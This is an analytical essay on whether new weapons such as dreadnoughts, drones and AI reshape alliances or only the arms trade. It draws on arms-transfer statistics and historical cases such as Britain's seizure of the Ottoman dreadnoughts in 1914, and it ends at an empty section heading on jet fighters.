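Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) is about power over networks, chiefly those for money and information. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub or shut others out. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments, cut off Iranian banks under European Union rules and American pressure.

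Farrell and Newman's argument can be extended to arms sales, although they were not writing about them. A rifle sold in 1910 still worked whatever the seller's government later thought of the buyer. If Marra's drones take their targets from Tolland's satellites, Tolland can make them useless in an afternoon, whereas withholding spare parts would take months to have the same effect. The more a weapon relies on continuing service, the more the buyer depends on the supplier's continued consent.

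This could tighten an alliance or strain it. Marra will hesitate to quarrel with Tolland, but if Tolland uses its power even once, Marra and every other customer will start to look for alternatives. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and threatened European companies with sanctions, Britain, France and Germany created INSTEX, their own payment channel for trade with Iran. It handled hardly any trade and closed in 2023, and none of the three countries left NATO. The owner of a hub can apparently make its allies very angry without losing them, though a drone supplier is easier to replace than a world payment system.

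Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* is about the problems that arise when allies with unequal technology try to fight together. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons or had not trained enough to use them, so a handful of countries did most of the bombing. He expects something similar with AI. Members that have it will complain that the others do too little, and the others may have less and less to contribute.

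Data is a further obstacle. Allies usually share intelligence as finished reports, which leave out how they got the information. An AI system that recognises missile sites needs many raw images, which can reveal what a country's satellites can and cannot see. If allies pool their data, an enemy can also mislead the system they all use by corrupting the records of the member with the weakest security.

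AI also shortens the time in which allied governments must agree. NATO has faced this problem before. Until 1978, its analysts thought the Warsaw Pact would need 30 days to prepare an attack, which left the allies about a week to decide what to do. Soviet modernisation cut the estimate to 14 days and the time for a decision to four days. NATO responded by giving its commanders more authority to order defensive measures on their own, improving its communications and holding more exercises.

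These are all level 2 changes. NATO changed its procedures in 1978 but kept its members, and Lin-Greenberg proposes similar remedies for AI: data-sharing agreements, common technical standards, and authority that governments delegate in advance. He also thinks a small member with unusual skill could gain influence, as Estonia did in NATO through its knowledge of cyber warfare. He wrote in 2020, so his evidence comes mostly from earlier technologies rather than from allies that had used AI in war.

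### Why a partner, and why that partner

Those who think alliances follow threats can reply, with good reason, that cost may explain why a state looks for a partner but not which partner it finds. In the warship example, any state with four ships to spare would meet the need, but the partner will be one that fears the same rival or asks for little in return, and those are political facts. *To Arm or to Ally?*, which examines American policy towards Israel and Taiwan, argues that great powers are selective too, offering alliances only to states whose interests closely match their own.

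This reply is right that politics determined the choice of ally. But if the state sought help because ships had become more expensive, the higher price still caused the alliance. The reply also doesn't address the credibility argument, since de Gaulle doubted whether any protector would keep its promise.

The arguments make different predictions, and they should be easiest to check against different weapons.

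| Argument | What should happen | Best place to look |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, when prices rise | States that the new price hits hardest ally, settle with a rival or turn neutral, even if no threat has grown | Dreadnoughts |
| Cost, when prices fall | States that can now defend themselves leave alliances or concede less to stay | Drones |
| Credibility | Allies seek their own weapons, or a share of control, once the enemy can strike their protector | Nuclear weapons |
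| Offence and defence | Allies commit themselves more firmly when leaders expect a quick war, provided there are several great powers | Europe in the dreadnought era |
| Dependence | Buyers stay close to a supplier they cannot replace, and look elsewhere after a denial | Jet fighters and drones |

The most useful way to separate the effect of cost from that of threat is to compare states that face the same enemy but differ in wealth. If threats drive alliances, rich and poor neighbours of a dangerous state should respond in much the same way when a costly new weapon appears, but if cost matters, the poorer ones should look for allies first.

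## The view that technology changes the arms trade more than alliances

New weapons may matter a great deal but mostly affect the arms trade rather than alliances. On this middle view, a new weapon changes which countries can make and sell the best arms, and therefore where other countries buy them. Alignment changes later, for political reasons, or not at all. If this view is right, suppliers (level 1) should change often, terms (level 2) sometimes, and membership (level 3) very rarely.

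The word "later" makes the view hard to test. Suppose Marra starts buying drones from Veria and signs a defence pact with it 15 years afterwards. A defender of the middle view can say that alignment simply moved later, while a critic can say that the drones started the shift. To rule out the critic's reading, the defender has to show that Marra would have signed the pact without buying the drones.

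### How a weapon passes down the tiers

The political scientist Keith Krause sorts the countries that make weapons into three tiers, which Jenkins (2019) summarises in *Arming Strategies and State Behavior*. First-tier states invent the most advanced weapons. Second-tier states invent little but can make most or all of what they need by adapting foreign inventions. Third-tier states mostly copy, and rely heavily on imported designs, technology and manufacturing skill. A new weapon spreads down the tiers in a wave as first-tier states develop it and eventually sell it, and other states copy the design.

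Krause finds three such waves. In the age of gunpowder and iron, craftsmen could copy a gun fairly easily, so producers got ahead by making more guns or slightly better ones. In the nineteenth century, coal and steam put the industries needed to make weapons out of most countries' reach. After 1945, more states could build some weapons, but most fell far behind in the knowledge needed to build the best ones.

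When Krause wrote *The dominance of first-tier producers and suppliers* (1992), the first tier consisted of the United States and the Soviet Union. France and Britain led the second tier. According to *Second-tier producers and suppliers* (Krause 1992), they had difficulty making weapons good enough for national independence and global status without overburdening their economies.

*Dependent production and exports in the third tier* (Krause 1992) gives three signs of a third-tier producer, any one of which is enough:

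- its weapons are far less sophisticated than the best available
- it can make sophisticated weapons of only one or two kinds
- it still imports the critical parts, and learns little beyond how to reproduce a design

The last of these is why Krause thinks states seldom move up a tier. A country that can assemble a jet but cannot design its engine has to wait for someone else to design the next one. Most third-tier states start making arms to escape their subordinate position, but he expects most of them to fail.

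This is somewhat at odds with the claim that new weapons reorder the arms trade. If movement between tiers is rare, the same few countries should keep leading as new weapons appear. The order should change mainly when the industrial basis of weapons changes, as it did with steam, rather than when an existing weapon such as the tank improves.

But several countries have risen a long way since Krause wrote. Israel is now the seventh-largest exporter of major arms and South Korea the ninth. RSIS's *Emerging Suppliers* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes the rise of new suppliers to defence industries that increasingly work across borders. A country can export a great deal this way and still be third-tier by Krause's last test, because it depends on foreign parts. The firm that supplies an aircraft's engine, or that firm's government, may then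 have a say over who gets the aircraft.

Scholars may soon be able to check how quickly weapons spread. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender 2025) introduces a dataset of when each state adopted 29 arms technologies between 1816 and 2023. The dataset would also help with a count of new weapons and alliances, since it includes many obscure weapons. It covers tanks, aircraft and armed drones but not warships or nuclear weapons, so it would miss two of the four cases here.

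### Starting to buy and continuing to buy

The most detailed statistical evidence on how alliances affect arms sales comes from *A Dynamic Separable Network Model with Actor Heterogeneity* (Lebacher, Thurner and Kauermann, 2018). The paper uses SIPRI's records for 171 countries from 1950 to 2016. For each year, it counts only whether one country delivered any major arms to another, so one patrol boat counts the same as a hundred fighters.

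An earlier study of the same trade had found that the best predictor of whether two countries would trade arms was whether they had done so before. That is true but not very informative, because selling to a new customer is a different decision from sending more to an old one. Lebacher and colleagues therefore modelled the two separately. If one country delivered no arms to another in 1960, for example, the pair goes into a model of whether deliveries start in 1961. If it did deliver arms, the pair goes into a model of whether deliveries continue. A factor can matter in one model and not the other, and its effect can grow or shrink over the decades.

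Arms sales tend to be repeated. Of roughly 19,000 recorded trades, only 33 per cent had no follow-up the next year. About 35 per cent lasted at least five years, and almost 10 per cent lasted more than 20 without a break. These appear to be yearly records, so a long relationship is counted many times. If so, each unbroken run ends with one trade that had no follow-up, so there were about 6,300 runs, averaging only three years. Many of the breaks probably mean little, since a small air force may receive aircraft once and then not again for a decade.

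The two models gave quite different results:

| Factor | Effect on starting | Effect on continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Formal alliance | Raises the chance, but less and less after the early Cold War | Raises it by a smaller amount |
| Different political systems | Lowers the chance | None |
| Buyer's military spending | Little until the late 1980s, then positive | Strongly positive throughout |
| Seller already supplies a third country that supplies the buyer | Raises the chance | Raises it about half as much |
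| Distance between capitals | None | None |

Lebacher and colleagues interpret this as a threshold of trust. A government will not send weapons to a country it does not trust at all, and an alliance or a similar political system helps a new buyer meet the threshold. After the first delivery, the buyer's budget matters more. The threshold seems to have fallen over time. During much of the Cold War, the superpowers often gave weapons to friends as aid, but by the late 1980s suppliers increasingly wanted payment.

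The largest upheaval in the network followed the Soviet collapse. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, both major exporters, ceased to exist, and long-standing partnerships between the blocs' members ended. Cuba and North Korea were among the importers whose position changed most. Ukraine and Bulgaria, however, exported to more countries than before, apparently because they were selling off what remained of the old defence industries. The study also attributes several other shifts to politics. France and Britain lost customers as their hold on former colonies weakened. Japan had the wealth and industry to export weapons but hardly did so, because its government adopted restrictive rules in 1967, tightened them in 1976 and lifted the ban only in 2014.

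This is good evidence that political change can reorganise the arms trade, but much weaker evidence about technology, because the model has no measure of it. The data do not distinguish a jet from a propeller aircraft. If a new missile had led twenty countries to change suppliers, the effect could have appeared only as an unexplained rise in one country's exports. The model is also good at predicting which old sales will continue but poor at predicting which new ones will happen. It is therefore missing something important about new sales, which might include the effect of new weapons.

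The alliance results also have limits. The study carries its treaty data forward from 2012 and counts non-aggression pacts along with defence pacts. Most importantly, it tests whether an alliance in one year makes a sale more likely in the next, but not whether sales lead to alliances. A shared enemy could also produce both, so Tolland might sign a treaty with Marra and send it tanks without either causing the other.

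A newer study of a single year finds less of a role for alliances. De Nicola, Fritz and colleagues (2022), in *Dependence matters*, modelled all deliveries of major arms in 2018. The coefficient for a defence pact was 0.35 with a standard error of 0.207, which is not statistically significant. Since the model works in log-odds, this means that a pact multiplied the odds of a delivery by about

e^0.35 ≈ 1.4

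with a 95 per cent range from roughly 0.95 to 2.1. So a pact might have had no effect, or it might have doubled the odds. A delivery in any of the previous three years multiplied the odds by about 26. This comparison is a little unfair to alliances, because if a pact in 1955 led to a first sale and the sales never stopped, the model credits the 2018 delivery mostly to habit.

Lebacher and Kauermann found something similar in the quantities traded. They compared several explanations for why some deliveries are larger or smaller than a country's wealth and politics would suggest. A model that linked each delivery to the buyer's and seller's other trades fitted the data better than one that linked it to their allies' trades.

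Alliances have still shaped how the arms trade is organised. Jenkins describes research showing that the Warsaw Pact's trade ran through the Soviet Union and the other members specialised in particular products, whereas NATO's members kept broader industries and traded more freely with one another.

### Who sells now, and why the shares moved

SIPRI's newest figures, from George and colleagues, show large changes in who sells arms. The first two columns show percentage shares of world exports of major arms.

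| Supplier | 2016–20 | 2021–25 | Change in volume | Largest customer, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36 | 42 | +27% | Saudi Arabia |
| France | 8.8 | 9.8 | +21% | India |
| Russia | 21 | 6.8 | −64% | India |
| Germany | 5.4 | 5.7 | +15% | Ukraine |
| China | 5.5 | 5.6 | +11% | Pakistan |
| Italy | 2.2 | 5.1 | +157% | Qatar |
| Israel | 3.1 | 4.4 | +56% | India |
| United Kingdom | 3.3 | 3.4 | +13% | Qatar |
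| South Korea | 2.6 | 3.0 | +24% | Poland |
| Spain | 2.4 | 2.3 | +7% | Saudi Arabia |

The fall in Russia's arms exports came largely from lower sales to Algeria, China and Egypt. Algeria is often secretive about what it buys, so the true fall may be smaller. China's total arms imports dropped by 72 per cent as it made more of its own weapons, the kind of rise that Krause thought rare. China and Russia moved closer politically in the same years, which suggests that arms sales and alignment do not necessarily go together.

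India has changed suppliers more gradually. Russia provided 70 per cent of its arms imports in 2011–15, 51 per cent in 2016–20 and 40 per cent in 2021–25, while France, Israel and the United States gained share. India has no defence pact with any of those three. Its relations with the West have become warmer, but tension with China could explain both the warmer relations and the purchases.

In Europe the main cause was war. Ukraine's share of the world's arms imports rose from 0.1 to 9.7 per cent, and European members of NATO more than doubled their imports. George and colleagues attribute the NATO members' increase to fear of Russia and doubts about whether the United States would defend its allies. Yet the American share of these countries' imports was 58 per cent in both periods, so they more than doubled their purchases of American arms while becoming less sure of American protection.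 Perhaps nobody else could supply what they wanted in time, or perhaps they hoped that large orders would keep the United States interested in defending them.

The same countries will probably remain the largest arms exporters for the next few years. At the end of 2025 the United States had 936 combat aircraft on order or preselected for export, France at least 180 and Russia at least 68. Türkiye, well known for its armed drones, more than doubled its arms exports but had only 1.8 per cent of the world total.

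These figures seem to strongly support the middle view's claim that alliances can stay the same while suppliers change. They give weaker support to its claim that technology changes the arms trade. China's progress in making its own arms is a clear case of spreading technology, and Israel has benefited from high demand for air defence, but invasion, aid and fear account for much of the rest of the change. However, a single five-year comparison made during a major war is not a fair test of technology's usual effect.

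### Does supply buy influence?

If arms sales gave suppliers much influence over buyers, a change at level 1 would eventually cause a change at level 3. Veria would sell drones to Marra, use the influence it gained to pull Marra away from Tolland, and gain a new ally.

*Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships* (Krause 1991) distinguishes three kinds of power that the superpowers sought through arms transfers. A supplier uses bargaining power to try to make the buyer meet a specific demand, for example by withholding spare parts until the buyer signs a ceasefire. Structural power lets the supplier alter a military balance, as when it arms one of two rivals. Hegemonic power is influence over how the buyer thinks about its own security, including whom it regards as the enemy. A supplier might gain this influence by training a generation of the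 buyer's officers. Only hegemonic power could make a buyer want to change sides, and it is the hardest to measure because a buyer that has come to share its supplier's view no longer needs to be pressured.

In *Arms as Influence* (1994), John Sislin examined American attempts during the Cold War to change a buyer's behaviour by offering or withholding arms, and judged that fewer than half succeeded. That is a respectable rate for diplomacy, but it is hard to interpret. Governments are more likely to try where they expect to succeed, which makes arms look more effective than they are. The count also omits buyers that gave way before anyone made a threat, which makes arms look less effective. Getting a base or a vote is also quite different from getting a new ally.

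American officials often defend arms sales by arguing that they give the United States influence, and that if it refuses to sell, the buyer will go elsewhere. These arguments are hard to reconcile. *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), a review by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, points out that a buyer who can easily go elsewhere has no reason to obey. If the supplier does have influence, it is because switching suppliers is difficult. A buyer that switches has to find the money, retrain its crews, build new repair chains and make the new equipment work with the old. It may also lose access to spare parts for weapons it already has.

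Pakistan did slowly move away from American weapons. The United States cut off or reduced military aid several times, notably over Pakistan's nuclear programme and after military coups. Pakistan still bought almost nothing from the Soviet Union, the only other country with weapons as advanced, because Cold War politics made it hard to change camps. It turned instead to China, which has been its largest supplier since the 1960s, although for decades Chinese arms were mostly simpler. Pakistan bought more of them as they improved, so technology helped determine how far it could switch. But it still wanted American support for its F-16 fighters and made some narrow concessions to keep it. American ties with India and Chinese investment in Pakistan also pushed it towards China, and the Stimson Center does not treat the weapons as the main cause.

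Turkey had far more reason to stay with its suppliers. The United States imposed an arms embargo on it in 1975 after Turkish forces occupied part of Cyprus. When Turkey could not buy American weapons, it bought overwhelmingly from other NATO members. It also invested in its own defence industry, and the imported share of its equipment fell from 70 to 30 per cent over the following decades. In 2019 it received Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and the United States removed it from the F-35 fighter programme. Turkey then left the Russian system inactive and asked for more F-16s, and it remained in NATO throughout.

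Turkey's reliance on American arms seems to have limited its choice of suppliers more than its actions. The Stimson Center finds it hard to identify any benefit to American policy from this dependence, given Turkey's actions in Syria and Iraq, its deeper relations with Moscow and its disputes with Greece. The two cases suggest that a supplier can lose a good deal of business, and most of its influence, without losing the ally. But two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and both quarrels began over policy, not over a new kind of weapon.

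Buyers also plan for these quarrels. Jenkins argues that they must choose between autonomy and military effectiveness. An army that buys all its weapons from one supplier fights better, because the weapons work together and the supplier maintains them, but that supplier can stop it from fighting. Using data on arms imports, he finds that states with good reason to fear an attack are more likely to buy from several suppliers. A threatened state loses most from a break with its supplier, as the Stimson Center observes, so it has the strongest reason to prepare for one, even if its forces become somewhat less effective.

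### Sales and refusals as signals

The political scientist Jennifer Spindel argues that arms sales matter partly because other governments take a sale as a sign that two states are politically close, and a refusal as a sign of distance. This helps explain Pakistan's attachment to its F-16s, which the Stimson Center describes as a source of national pride and a mark of the country's standing with Washington, apart from their use in battle.

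Signals of this kind could support the middle view. If Tolland sells Marra its best drone because the two are already close, the sale reveals their existing alignment. New weapons would then give governments new ways to show whom they trust, without changing whom they trust. That would also explain why allies start trading more readily than other states.

But a buyer can learn from a refusal where it stands with the supplier. Marra may have believed that Tolland would defend it in any war. If Tolland then sells the drone to another ally and not to Marra, Marra learns that it ranks lower than it thought, and may reasonably wonder whether Tolland would honor the treaty. A level 1 dispute could become a level 3 break this way even if Marra could easily do without the drone. The most advanced weapons should be the riskiest to refuse, because suppliers offer them to so few states that being left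 out is informative.

The reason for a refusal should matter too. Marra will take less offence if Tolland sells the drone to nobody, or has none to spare, than if Tolland sells it to Marra's neighbour. If the signal causes the offence, Marra should be angry even when it finds an equally good drone elsewhere the next day, whereas its anger should fade at that point if only the missing weapon matters.

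## Dreadnoughts, 1906–1922: did the ships or the German threat move Britain?

The dreadnought battleship had a good chance of changing alliances, if any new weapon could, because it appeared when there were still several great powers to choose from as allies. Britain built the first one and had the largest fleet of older ships, which the dreadnought made less valuable. Over the same years, Britain went from having hardly any allies to fighting beside Japan, France and Russia.

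### What the ship changed

HMS *Dreadnought* joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, only fourteen months after work on it began. It displaced 18,000 tons and carried ten 12-inch guns, while a modern battleship of the year before displaced about 13,000 tons and carried four (Echevarria 2015, *Strategy and Arms Races*). Its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, faster than any other battleship.

Carrying big guns of a single size also made distant targets easier to hit. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where their shells splashed, and on older ships the splashes from smaller guns confused them. Navies wanted to fight at longer range because torpedoes were making it dangerous to come close.

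Other navies were working on the same idea. Japan began an all-big-gun battleship five months before Britain did but could not get enough 12-inch guns to finish it as planned, and the United States was already designing one. Calouro (2022) reports in *Dreadnoughts and Super-Dreadnoughts* that The Times in 1910 judged HMS Dreadnought more an evolution than a revolution. Ross argues in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that Admiral John Fisher, who pushed the design through, did not want to revive the battleship. In Ross's account, Fisher was short of money and hoped to rely on submarines and fast armoured cruisers, and he meant the ship to demonstrate technology that would make battleships obsolete.

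*Dreadnought* cost about £1.8 million, only about a tenth more than the last British battleships of the old type. Germany's costs rose more. Its first dreadnoughts cost about 37 million marks each, against about 24 million for their predecessors, and it had to widen the Kiel Canal so they could pass through.

The larger cost to Britain was the lost value of ships it already had. By Echevarria's count, *Dreadnought* made about 50 British capital ships (battleships and large cruisers) obsolete. Britain never lost its lead, though critics have accused Fisher of erasing it, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. By 1913, on Echevarria's figures, Britain had 40 older battleships to Germany's 21 (1.9 to 1) and 29 dreadnoughts to Germany's 17 (1.7 to 1). Germany had fewer old ships to lose, so it gained ground, as Horowitz would expect, but not very much.

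### Two of the three agreements came first

Britain signed its alliance with Japan in January 1902 and its Entente with France in April 1904. Work on *Dreadnought* began in October 1905, so the ship caused neither. Britain signed its agreement with Russia in August 1907, nine months after the ship entered service. But Germany had only just started building its first dreadnoughts that summer, and none was ready until 1909.

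The case that technology moved Britain is stronger if it starts before 1906. According to Albert Chavez's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz treats the whole battle fleet as the innovation, with the dreadnought as its best-known form, and distinguishes it from the "flotilla" of torpedo boats and submarines. Battle fleets had been growing more expensive since 1889, when Britain adopted the two-power standard, a promise to keep its navy as strong as any other two combined. Parliament paid for ten battleships in five years to discourage competitors, but France and Russia spent more in response, and Britain then planned another twelve. British naval spending rose from roughly £14 million in 1889 to £37 million in 1904.

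This expense affected the alliance with Japan, much as the cost argument predicts. In September 1901 Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the navy, warned the cabinet that Britain had four battleships in Chinese waters and that France and Russia would soon have nine. Britain could send more only by weakening itself at home. With Japan's ships added, Britain's side would have eleven battleships to their nine.

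The cost argument explains Britain's 1907 settlement with Russia less well. By then Fisher had scrapped many old ships and brought others home, and naval spending had fallen to about £31 million, below its level three years earlier.

The case for threat also needs qualifying, because Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan was not mainly a response to Germany. Both countries were worried about Russia in China and Korea. Each promised to stay neutral if the other fought one power and to join in if it fought two, which was in practice a warning to France not to help Russia. The agreements of 1904 and 1907 dealt with quarrels outside Europe. In 1904 France accepted Britain's position in Egypt, and Britain accepted France's plans for Morocco. In 1907 Britain and Russia settled their rivalry in Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. Neither agreement obliged Britain to fight.

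Britain had good reasons to settle these quarrels even without the threat of a German fleet. When Japan and Russia went to war in February 1904, Britain was allied to Japan and France to Russia, and neither Britain nor France wanted to be drawn in. Japan's victory then weakened Russia and made it more willing to compromise.

German policy did more to turn these settlements into a partnership against Germany. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. He thought the risk of fighting it would frighten Britain into sharing colonies and markets. German laws of 1898 and 1900 provided for this fleet years before *Dreadnought*, and the second aimed at 38 battleships. Tirpitz also assumed that Britain would not ally with another naval power, and Echevarria thinks Britain's agreements with Japan and Russia ruined the plan. Germany's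 threats over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 only rallied other states against it. Echevarria sees the arms race as more an effect of these policies than a cause.

German dreadnoughts alarmed Britain but American ones did not, which supports him. In 1906 the annual *Jane's Fighting Ships* ranked the American fleet second in the world and the German fleet fifth. The United States then built dreadnoughts too, but Britain did not seek an ally against it. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany, and he did not count American ships in the comparison.

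The naval race was effectively over by mid-1913, when Germany was putting more of its money into its army. If the race had been keeping Britain close to France and Russia, those ties should then have loosened a little, but they did not. Phillip Karber points out in his foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023) that war came even though Britain had won the battleship race.

Battle fleets help explain why Britain wanted a partner in the Pacific in 1902. They explain much less about why it settled its disputes with France and Russia, and the dreadnought explains almost nothing about Britain's choice of partners.

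### Dividing the seas with France

The new ships most clearly affected how Britain and France worked together. In 1912 Britain withdrew its battleships from Malta to Gibraltar and home waters, and France moved its Atlantic battleships from Brest to Toulon. This left France to guard the western Mediterranean and Britain to guard the Channel and the North Sea.

Dreadnoughts were a major reason for this. Germany had passed another naval law that year and would keep more ships ready for battle, so Britain wanted its trained crews at home. Germany's allies, Austria-Hungary and Italy, were also finishing dreadnoughts, which the older British ships at Malta were unlikely to beat. Replacing those older ships with modern ones would have meant either weakening the North Sea fleet or building still more.

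This was a level 2 change, or as close to one as two states without an alliance can come. Neither country joined or left an alliance. In letters of November 1912, Britain and France promised to consult each other if either expected an attack, and stated that the placing of their fleets did not commit them to fight together. But France had left its northern coast almost undefended, and many people in both countries felt that Britain now owed France protection.

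The 1912 division of naval labour between Britain and France made neutrality more awkward for Britain in 1914, but it did not decide whether Britain went to war. On 2 August the cabinet promised that the navy would stop any German naval attack on the French coast. The next day Germany offered to leave that coast alone if Britain stayed neutral. This offer would have met Britain's naval obligation in full, but Britain still went to war on 4 August, after German troops had entered Belgium.

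### What the exporters got for their ships

Few countries could build dreadnoughts, and those that could were happy to sell them. One ship could take a large part of a small state's budget, so if sales on this scale led buyers to align with sellers, the dreadnought trade should show it.

Brazil received two British-built dreadnoughts in 1910, before France or Russia had any in service. Argentina and Chile responded by ordering two each, Argentina from American shipyards and Chile from British ones. None of the three made an alliance with its supplier. Argentina and Chile stayed neutral throughout the First World War. Brazil declared war on Germany in 1917 because German submarines had sunk its merchant ships.

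Japan was already Britain's ally when it ordered the battlecruiser *Kongō* from the British firm Vickers in 1910. It had also bought British battleships in the 1890s, before the alliance, so trade and friendship had developed together. Japan built *Kongō*'s three sister ships at home with British help and then stopped needing foreign yards. The alliance lasted about ten years after that.

Britain's most deliberate attempt to gain influence through naval aid was in the Ottoman Empire. *Keeping the Germans Out of the Straits* (Seligmann, 2016) uses British government papers to show that officials supplied ships and a naval mission mainly to keep Germany out. German officers were already training the Ottoman army, and one official wrote in 1910 that a German admiral would organise the navy if Britain refused. Another worried about training officers "who will eventually fight against us". In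 early 1914 the chief of the Admiralty's war staff still thought the dreadnoughts being built in Britain would help resist German interference.

Britain's commercial ties with the Ottomans were very close. According to Conlin's *'Our Dear Reşadiye'* (2021), Vickers supplied everything for the Ottoman dreadnought *Reşadiye*, down to the officers' sword belts, and lent some of the money to pay for it. In December 1913 the firm agreed to run the Ottoman naval yards as a joint venture. In April 1914 Vickers and Armstrong, another British builder, won the largest Ottoman defence contract yet, worth almost £4 million. Three months later the Ottomans asked Germany for an alliance.

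Governments also had trouble controlling where the ships went. Brazil ordered a third dreadnought, the *Rio de Janeiro*, then decided it could not afford the ship. Churchill wrote to the bank handling the sale, first saying that Brazil should keep the ship and later that he would not object to Greece as a buyer. But Brazil sold it to the Ottomans in December 1913, and a French bank lent the Ottomans the money against the wishes of the French foreign ministry. The United States did better with the Argentine ships. Its contract gave it first refusal on any resale, and it pressed Argentina to keep the ships because they contained the latest American guns and equipment.

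Russia expected to face these Ottoman ships in the Black Sea and complained to Britain in May 1914, but the two countries' partnership survived the dispute. The historian Sean McMeekin has argued that Russia was so alarmed by the prospect of five Ottoman dreadnoughts that it chose war that summer. Seligmann replies that there were only ever two. The other three belonged to Chile and Argentina, and Russia knew this, since it was still trying to buy the Chilean ships in March.

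### The two ships Britain seized

As war approached, Churchill took both Ottoman dreadnoughts, the *Reşadiye* and the *Sultan Osman* (formerly the *Rio de Janeiro*), for the Royal Navy. According to a popular account, this drove the Ottomans into alliance with Germany. If this is true, it is an excellent example of a refused weapon causing a level 3 change.

The table combines Conlin's dates with those in Mustafa Aksakal's *The Ottoman Road to War in 1914* (2008).

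| 1914 | The ships | The alliance |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | | Enver Pasha, the war minister, asks the German ambassador for an alliance, and the ambassador advises against it |
| 24 July | | Kaiser Wilhelm II overrules his ambassador |
| 27–28 July | | The grand vizier proposes terms, and Germany replies with a draft |
| 31 July | British sailors board the *Reşadiye* | Germany agrees that the treaty will run until 1918 |
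| 1 August | Britain decides to confiscate both ships, on Aksakal's dating | Germany authorises its ambassador to sign |
| 2 August | | The two sides sign in secret at four in the afternoon |
| 3 August | Britain requisitions the *Sultan Osman*, on Conlin's dating | The Ottomans declare armed neutrality |
| 10 August | Two German warships enter the Dardanelles | |

Britain began seizing the ships a day or two before the alliance was signed on 2 August, but after the Ottomans had proposed it and Germany had accepted most of it. Karpat, another historian of the empire, dates the formal proposal to 28 July, which is still three days before anyone boarded a ship. On 3 August the German ambassador, who had signed the treaty, was still warning Berlin that Britain would take the ships if the Ottomans declared war. He evidently did not know that Britain was already taking them, so the seizure is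 unlikely to have played much part in the negotiations.

Fear that Britain would seize the ships might have mattered earlier. In April 1914 the Ottoman navy minister asked for stronger assurances that Britain could not take ships on order there. But the Ottomans had wanted a great-power ally for years and had not been particular about which one. In 1911 they proposed an alliance to Britain, which declined, according to a blog post by The Middle East Journal's editor (2014).

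Aksakal argues that Ottoman leaders feared Russia, which wanted control of the straits at Constantinople, and saw the crisis of July 1914 as a chance to escape isolation. They proposed a treaty against Russia alone, and rejected a German draft that would have lasted only as long as the crisis because they wanted protection afterwards. Aksakal told Dorfman (2014), in *The Ottoman Road to War*, that Germany had turned down earlier Ottoman approaches. The change in late July was therefore mostly Germany's, and came from the Kaiser's fear of losing the Ottomans to his enemies.

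The seizure probably had more effect on what happened next. The Ottomans did not enter the war until the end of October, and the seizure did Britain a lot of harm in those three months. History Ireland's *Seizure of the Sultan Osman and Reşadiye* calls it probably the most important event in poisoning relations with Britain. The article also repeats the story that the ships were fully paid for. Ottoman newspapers had told the public that millions of small donations had bought them, and even Churchill believed it. Conlin uses bank records to show that loans financed the *Reşadiye*, and that only 36 per cent of its total cost, including interest, had been paid.

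The story made it hard for the Ottoman government to accept a settlement. Britain offered compensation and a guarantee against Greek attack, but the grand vizier replied that no government could sell ships bought by national subscription. When he changed his mind on 9 September, the Admiralty would not pay a lump sum because the Ottomans had by then let in two German warships, the battlecruiser *Goeben* and the light cruiser *Breslau*. Enver had asked for these ships on 1 August while planning with his new ally, Germany, which later provided a large loan as well. Conlin concludes that the British seizure was at most a contributing factor in the Ottoman decision to fight.

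Britain also took warships being built for Chile, Norway and Brazil, and four destroyers meant for Greece. None of these states joined Germany, and Brazil and Greece eventually fought against it. The comparison with the Ottoman Empire is imperfect, because these states had no reason to fear Russia and Chile negotiated a price for its battleship. Still, it suggests that losing a ship, even in an insulting way, was not enough to make a country change sides.

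### The end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance

After the war, Britain gave up its alliance with Japan and agreed to limit its battleships within a few months. The United States hosted the main naval powers in Washington from November 1921. In December, Britain, Japan, the United States and France signed the Four-Power Treaty, which ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance and committed the four countries to respect one another's Pacific islands and consult in a dispute. In February 1922, they and Italy signed a treaty limiting battleships to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

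This was a level 3 change, since a consultation pact replaced a promise to fight. By then the dreadnought was no longer new, but it had become extremely expensive. The United States was already building ships that would have given it a stronger battle fleet than Britain's within a few years. Britain owed the United States a great deal of money and had just ordered four battlecruisers more than twice the size of *Dreadnought*. Japan was spending about a third of its government's budget on its navy. According to the cost argument, Britain ended its alliance with Japan because keeping it would have meant an arms race with a richer country.

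Alternatively, Britain may have given way to political pressure. Americans disliked the alliance and feared having to fight both its members, although a 1911 clause was meant to excuse Britain from any war with the United States. Canada's prime minister, Arthur Meighen, argued against renewal at a conference of the empire's governments in the summer of 1921, because Canada would suffer first from any quarrel between London and Washington. Australia and New Zealand wanted to keep the alliance because they hoped it would restrain Japan. All three countries depended on the same expensive British navy, so their disagreement is better explained by which large neighbour each worried about.

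The alliance had also lost its enemies. Germany had surrendered its fleet, and Russia was recovering from revolution and civil war. Without a common threat, Britain had less reason to put up with American complaints. But the British cabinet still leaned towards some form of renewal in May 1921, so losing the common threat was not enough by itself to end the alliance.

Pressure and cost are hard to separate because the American fleet was a large part of what made American displeasure alarming. The most useful evidence would be British cabinet and Admiralty papers from before the conference that discuss one without the other. Cost was the main reason for dropping the alliance if ministers were willing to renew it once they had a limit on American battleships, and pressure was the main reason if they would have dropped it even without a naval agreement. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation,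 arrived in Washington with a draft agreement to replace the alliance before the Americans had revealed how many ships they were prepared to scrap. That somewhat favours political pressure, though Balfour knew how many ships they were building.

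## Jet fighters: do sales make allies or follow them?

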